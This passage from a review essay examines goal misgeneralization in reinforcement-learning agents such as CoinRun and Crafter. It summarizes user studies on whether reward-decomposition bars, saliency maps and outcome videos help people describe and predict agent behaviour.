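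The 2020 team had seen a related problem, which also came from correlated features. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total in training, but they predict opposite changes in value for a wall without a coin.

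We could understand the critic perfectly and still not know what the actor pursued. A critic that correctly valued coins could have trained an actor that only moves right, because moving right always led to the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls levels "non-distinguishing" if much the same behaviour earns reward under both the true goal and a proxy goal. All the ordinary CoinRun levels were non-distinguishing by this definition.

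Varied rewards don't always solve the problem either. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns reward for apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields protect it. Agents trained on short episodes met monsters almost all the time. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned them reward in training.

### Nothing to decompose

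Reward decomposition would not have helped with CoinRun, because its reward has only one part. The component value for "coin" would equal the total value, and a component for "end of level" would always be zero, since reaching the end earns nothing by itself.

In a changed level, the critic's estimate could rise as the agent approached a bare wall, and a display would show this as an increase in the expected coin reward. That would correctly describe what the critic had learned to predict, but the component's name could easily mislead readers into thinking the agent was pursuing the coin.

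Splitting the value by when the reward was expected might have been more useful. If the coin were 10 steps away and the wall 60, a predicted reward 60 steps ahead would suggest that the agent expected it at the wall. This again works only in changed levels, because in ordinary ones the agent reaches both at about the same time.

### Tests since then

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal instead of explaining it. Their algorithm used unlabelled images from 50 changed levels to produce two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. Both fitted the original training, so a person chose between them by looking at two example images. This choice supplied information that the ordinary levels did not contain. The retrained agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of changed levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued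 the average of the two goals without this choice. The algorithm is proprietary and several of its developers work for the company that owns it, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Other studies have also identified goals by changing the agent's situation. In another experiment from 2021, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow gem usually chose a yellow star over a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the gem through a specific colour channel of the image. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, examined the attention of an agent that plays Minecraft, but they uncovered a mistaken goal by intervening on what the agent saw. The agent mistook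 a villager in brown clothes, standing still under green leaves, for a tree trunk and punched him to death.

A later saliency study of CoinRun, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares five agents by how varied their attention is and how quickly it changes. Agents with an added reward for curiosity developed stronger attention, while a DQN agent's attention was diffuse. Neither measure can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs to the wall.

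*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures preferences from behaviour by giving each colour and shape an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for how strongly an agent prefers objects with that feature. Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept valuing features that only the first goal had, and reversing the order of the goals could change what they preferred. The final reward function alone would not have revealed these preferences.

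Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) report the most direct recent test of a critic in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a PPO agent in Crafter, where it can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for a random ranking.

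Naderi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the critic learned the rule, but a critic that simply added one amount of value for the diamond and another for the pickaxe would pass the same test. Checking whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe would be more informative. They made this kind of comparison for water and found that, in 82.25 percent of states, visible water added the most value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

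The same design would suit CoinRun. Comparing levels with and without the coin, and with and without the end wall, would measure how much each adds to the critic's estimate. Recording the action probabilities at the same time would show whether the actor responds in the same way.

Unlike CoinRun, Crafter also has a reward with natural parts. The agent earns 1 for each new achievement and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. In 69 percent of 10,000 test episodes, the agent killed itself by walking into lava, which carries no penalty. In about 72 percent of these cases, the value estimate just before was negative. The researchers suggest that the agent was avoiding the small penalties for losing health. When they trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped. They trained their main agent only once. They also note that a single number may be too restrictive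 a way to represent a value. Separate value estimates for achievements and health would have let them check directly whether expected health losses made the overall estimate negative.

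## Whether people understand and predict the agent better

Naderi and colleagues trained the Crafter agent themselves and knew what to look for in its value estimates. Most user studies test people who have never studied AI. These studies measure whether people can describe how an agent works and, separately, whether they can predict what it will do next. Someone could correctly describe the vase robot as trading speed against breakage without knowing how close the vase has to be before the robot takes the detour.

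### A tank game with 124 participants

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which chart the component values for each action. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the same experiment in more detail.

The researchers wrote a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants. Each round, the tank must attack an object in one quadrant. The agent earns points for harming enemies and loses points for harming friends. After destroying its target, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left.

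The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. They formed four groups of about 31 people. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars and one also saw both.

All participants watched the same 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted what the tank would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the actual attack and their group's explanation of it, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

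### Describing the agent

A description earned full marks if it covered four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Finer points earned small bonuses, and mistakes lowered the mark.

The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = .005). Neither explanation alone produced significantly higher scores than no explanation. Anderson and colleagues then pooled the groups. The 62 people who had seen reward bars scored higher than the 62 who had not (p = .0123), while the difference for saliency maps was only marginal (p = .0858). Both comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so part of each effect may come from the combination.

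Reward bars also made some marks easier to earn. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. The tutorial had told them that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, so they could read this idea almost directly from the chart. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the tank behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps.

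### Predicting the next attack

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and no group was best throughout. On decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with no explanations did best.

People given both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. At every decision, they needed more time than the game and each explanation would add up to separately. However, they could view up to four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had only one, so the amount of material may have caused some of the difficulty.

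Decision 6 shows how a good description can lead to a bad prediction. The marking scheme gave credit for writing that the agent generally prefers healthy targets, and deducted points for writing that it picks weak ones. One person who saw no explanations predicted this attack correctly, reasoning that the target had the lowest health of any enemy. Another, who had seen both explanations, got it wrong, partly because they believed that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which was a better general rule but didn't fit this case.

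Reward bars seemed most useful when an enemy tank was on the map. Many people expected the agent to protect a friendly city from the tank, but it ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy. The reward had components for forts, towns and cities but none for enemy tanks, so people could learn from the bars that attacking a tank brought little reward. On all three decisions with an enemy tank, the two groups that saw reward bars made the most accurate predictions.

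Anderson and colleagues count only 19 correct predictions on the hardest of the three decisions, 13 of them (68 percent) by people who had seen the bars. Half of all participants had seen the bars, so this split could easily be chance.

The bars did change how people reasoned. On average, members of the reward group guessed what the next chart would look like and worked out the action from that in 3.5 of the 14 decisions, while the saliency group did the equivalent once. The reward group also referred less often to the current state of the game. Reasoning this way didn't reliably improve their predictions, and on decision 10 every one of them was wrong. People who had seen reward bars also reported significantly more mental effort than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = .007).

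### The exaggerated penalty for hitting friends

The bars showed large predicted penalties for harming friends, even for many actions that attacked enemies. Yet the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other target. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia".

The cause was the decomposed Sarsa algorithm, whose values include the effects of the agent's random exploration during training. At the end of training, the agent still took one action in ten at random. On a map with two friends and two enemies, half of the random attacks would hit a friend. The values therefore included a penalty for hitting a friend in about 5 percent of attacks on such maps, even though the trained agent no longer made those random attacks.

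The reward bars showed the agent's estimates accurately, but anyone who read them as a forecast of its behaviour would have wrongly expected the tank to attack its friends. Only 8 of the 124 participants described the exaggerated penalty, and all 8 were among the 62 who had seen the bars.

The penalty may still have been a real reason for some of the agent's choices, because the agent chose actions by adding these values. A tank that lives longer has more chances to harm an ally, so the inflated penalty made the agent undervalue a long life. The participant with the best description concluded that the tank attacked the largest, healthiest fort in order to take damage, which would protect its allies later. One could test this by correcting the friendly-damage values and checking whether the tank chose different targets.

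### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recruited people online and asked them to rank agents' priorities. One study used four highway-driving agents and had 127 participants after exclusions. The other used three Ms. Pac-Man agents and had 159.

Participants compared two kinds of reward at a time, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or that it was indifferent. Only some participants saw reward bars. Some saw situations selected by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS, which picks those where the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-values, while the others saw a random sample from the agent's play.

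Reward bars improved the rankings in both studies, whether situations were sampled randomly (p = .014 on the highway, p < .001 in Ms. Pac-Man) or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS (p = .018 and p < .001). HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = .002), and adding it to reward bars made no significant difference overall. The bars helped even though people who had them saw only still images, while people without them watched short videos, which gave more context.

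The exception was agents with similar priorities. One highway agent earned 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes. These are the average shares of correct answers about it:

| | Random situations | HIGHLIGHTS situations |
|---|---|---|
| No reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| Reward bars | 44% | 55% |

The combination of HIGHLIGHTS and bars did best here, but the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap (34 to 54 percent and 41 to 69 percent). For a Ms. Pac-Man agent with similar Q-values for ghosts and ordinary pills, the choice of situations mattered more than the bars. About 30 percent of participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS situations identified the agent's priority, whether or not they also saw bars. Among those who saw random situations, 20 percent did so with bars and 12 percent without.

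Septon and colleagues state that the component values reflect the agent's true decision-making policy. This is correct in that the agent picks the action with the highest sum of these values. But the values came from HRA, which estimates each component as if the agent would act for that component alone, so they don't reliably predict the rewards the agent will receive.

As a sanity check, the researchers trained one highway agent with HRA and another with an ordinary network. Both earned similar total rewards, which suggests that splitting the value did not harm the driving. As in Lunar Lander, this result doesn't show that the component values were accurate. The highway bars also covered only the three positive rewards, with no separate component for the crash penalty.

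### What counts as a priority

In the highway environment, the researchers had set the agents' priorities through the reward weights, but this didn't work in Ms. Pac-Man. One agent received the standard rewards of 1 for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze has so many. The researchers therefore determined each agent's priorities by watching several full games and examining its Q-values.

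The reward bars show the components of those same Q-values. Participants who could read the chart therefore saw part of the information used to set the correct answers, which may have contributed to the strong result in Ms. Pac-Man.

The example also shows that "priority" can mean several things. Suppose an agent expects to eat 30 pills worth 1 each and one ghost worth 20. The ghost is worth more than any single pill, but the pills make up more of the expected return. If the agent could have only one pill or one ghost, it might still choose the ghost. Asking which the agent "cares about more" could refer to the reward for each item, its share of the expected return, or the agent's choice between one of each.

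People can also rank the agent's priorities correctly and still mispredict what it will do. In the earlier example with the gold and the gem, someone reading HRA's values would correctly conclude that gold is worth more, but might expect the agent to collect it, when in fact the agent waits forever.

An answer key based on reward weights is also valid only if training gave the agent the intended goal. In CoinRun, such a key would wrongly list "the coin" as the correct answer. A study could avoid this mistake by basing its key on what the agent does in situations like the levels where the coin was moved.

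### Saliency maps on behaviour summaries

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar study that used saliency maps instead of reward bars. The study had 133 participants and used three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent received the game's normal reward, one earned reward only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it.

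Participants watched videos of each agent, described its strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They also chose which of two agents they would rather have play for them. As in Septon's study, the situations came either from HIGHLIGHTS or from a random sample, and some participants saw saliency maps over the videos.

HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved the choice of objects. Saliency maps made no significant difference in either task. There was a weak trend (p < .1) towards better written descriptions when people saw maps together with HIGHLIGHTS. Maps may also have helped people compare agents when the situations were random, but this trend was also weak. With about 33 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

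Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. The highlighting moved with the video, which made it hard to follow, and people were unsure what to conclude from it. One participant couldn't decide whether an AI that looked around the board was better than one that focused on a small area.

The saliency maps helped people notice that the agent relied heavily on Pac-Man's position. Huber and colleagues concluded that they were useful for finding what an agent attends to, while summaries of its behaviour were more useful for identifying its goals.

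### Showing outcomes next to reward bars

Videos of possible outcomes and bar charts of reward components may complement each other. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested this with three highway-driving agents. Its method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action in a simulator and then follow its own policy for seven more steps. A video shows the outcome alongside that of the action the agent chose.

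Participants had to say which of two kinds of reward the agent cared about more. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three types. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
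| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either part alone (p ≤ .001). Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped, but practice can't explain the same result in the first study.

It is less clear how useful each part was alone. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random guessing. Guessing would score about 33 percent if people could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in Septon's study, but 50 percent if they had to pick one of the two rewards, in which case neither part alone would have beaten it.

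The study supports showing component values next to predicted futures, but it generated those futures with a simulator rather than a world model, and took the component values from HRA. It measured only whether people recognised the agent's preferences, not whether they could predict its actions.

The method also has a practical limit. When the researchers selected situations by the gap between Q-values, the agent usually returned to its original path after the forced action, so the two outcomes looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of alternative actions instead of one.

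### Identifying the agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from saliency maps. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

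The study had 100 participants. They saw a situation with one type of explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
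| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

The expected rewards came from the time-split method that Towers and colleagues introduced in 2024. Most of its advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5 percent of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign alone. They identified the other three agents about 30 percent of the time on average.

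With SARFA, people did no better than guessing, but their mistakes followed a pattern. For every agent, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers said it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagreed about which features matter for a goal. A saliency map also doesn't show how the agent uses a highlighted object. An agent needs to know where the ghosts are whether it is avoiding them or seeking them.

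*Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced SARFA, reported from human studies in chess that SARFA's saliency maps were easier to interpret than earlier ones. The two findings are compatible, because one saliency map can be clearer than another without revealing a long-term goal.

People did best with the video, but they were still wrong almost half the time. The video shows the agent's behaviour rather than the reasons for it, so people may have recognised the goal just by watching the agent pursue it.

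### Developers looking for faults

Few studies have tested these explanations with developers, the people most likely to use them. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) criticises earlier work for neglecting whether explanations are useful in practice. Its user study found that the LangXRL system helped reinforcement learning developers, but LangXRL uses counterfactual explanations rather than reward bars or saliency maps.

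Some evidence suggests that saliency maps can expose a planted fault. Anderson and colleagues recount that Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to game frames and trained agents that relied on them. Saliency maps helped people without AI expertise identify these agents. This is an easy case because the map highlights something that clearly shouldn't matter. A fault is much harder to notice when the agent relies on the right object in the wrong way.

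Component values have helped researchers find real faults, such as the positive estimates for a speed penalty in Lunar Lander. But those researchers were examining their own agents, and nobody measured whether they would have found the faults without the component values. No published experiment seems to have compared how many faults developers find when one group has reward bars or saliency maps and another has neither.

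### Why a satisfying explanation may be wrong

People's ratings are a poor measure of how much they have learned. In Amitai's first study, people who saw only a summary of the agent's behaviour gave it an average satisfaction score of 5.4 out of 7, although they answered only 31 percent of the questions correctly. People who saw outcome videos and reward bars gave an average score of 5.29 and answered 64 percent correctly. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked this combination last, and one of them called it too confusing.

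Other studies found the same mismatch. In Septon's highway study, satisfaction was about the same with and without reward bars. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested altered game images that would lead the agent to choose a different action. The images helped people understand the agents' strategies, but didn't satisfy them. In Towers and colleagues' 2025 study, participants' ratings of their own understanding didn't correlate with their accuracy. When they read a description of the agent's next action, their more confident answers were less likely to be correct.

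An explanation can satisfy people without being faithful because they can't observe the agent's calculations. They can judge only whether the explanation is clear and fits what they expect. A saliency map that only traces object outlines can pass both tests.

A direct test would give some participants a false explanation, such as the reward bars of a differently trained agent. If they were as satisfied as participants who saw the real explanation, satisfaction couldn't be evidence that the real one was faithful. If they predicted the agent's behavior just as accurately, the real explanation wasn't helping people predict it. None of the studies of reward bars or saliency maps described here included such a group.

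If an agent does what most people would do, participants can predict its actions without learning anything from an explanation. The situations with enemy tanks in Anderson's game are a better test because common sense suggests the wrong action. A larger study could use many such situations and compare people who see accurate explanations with people who see false ones.
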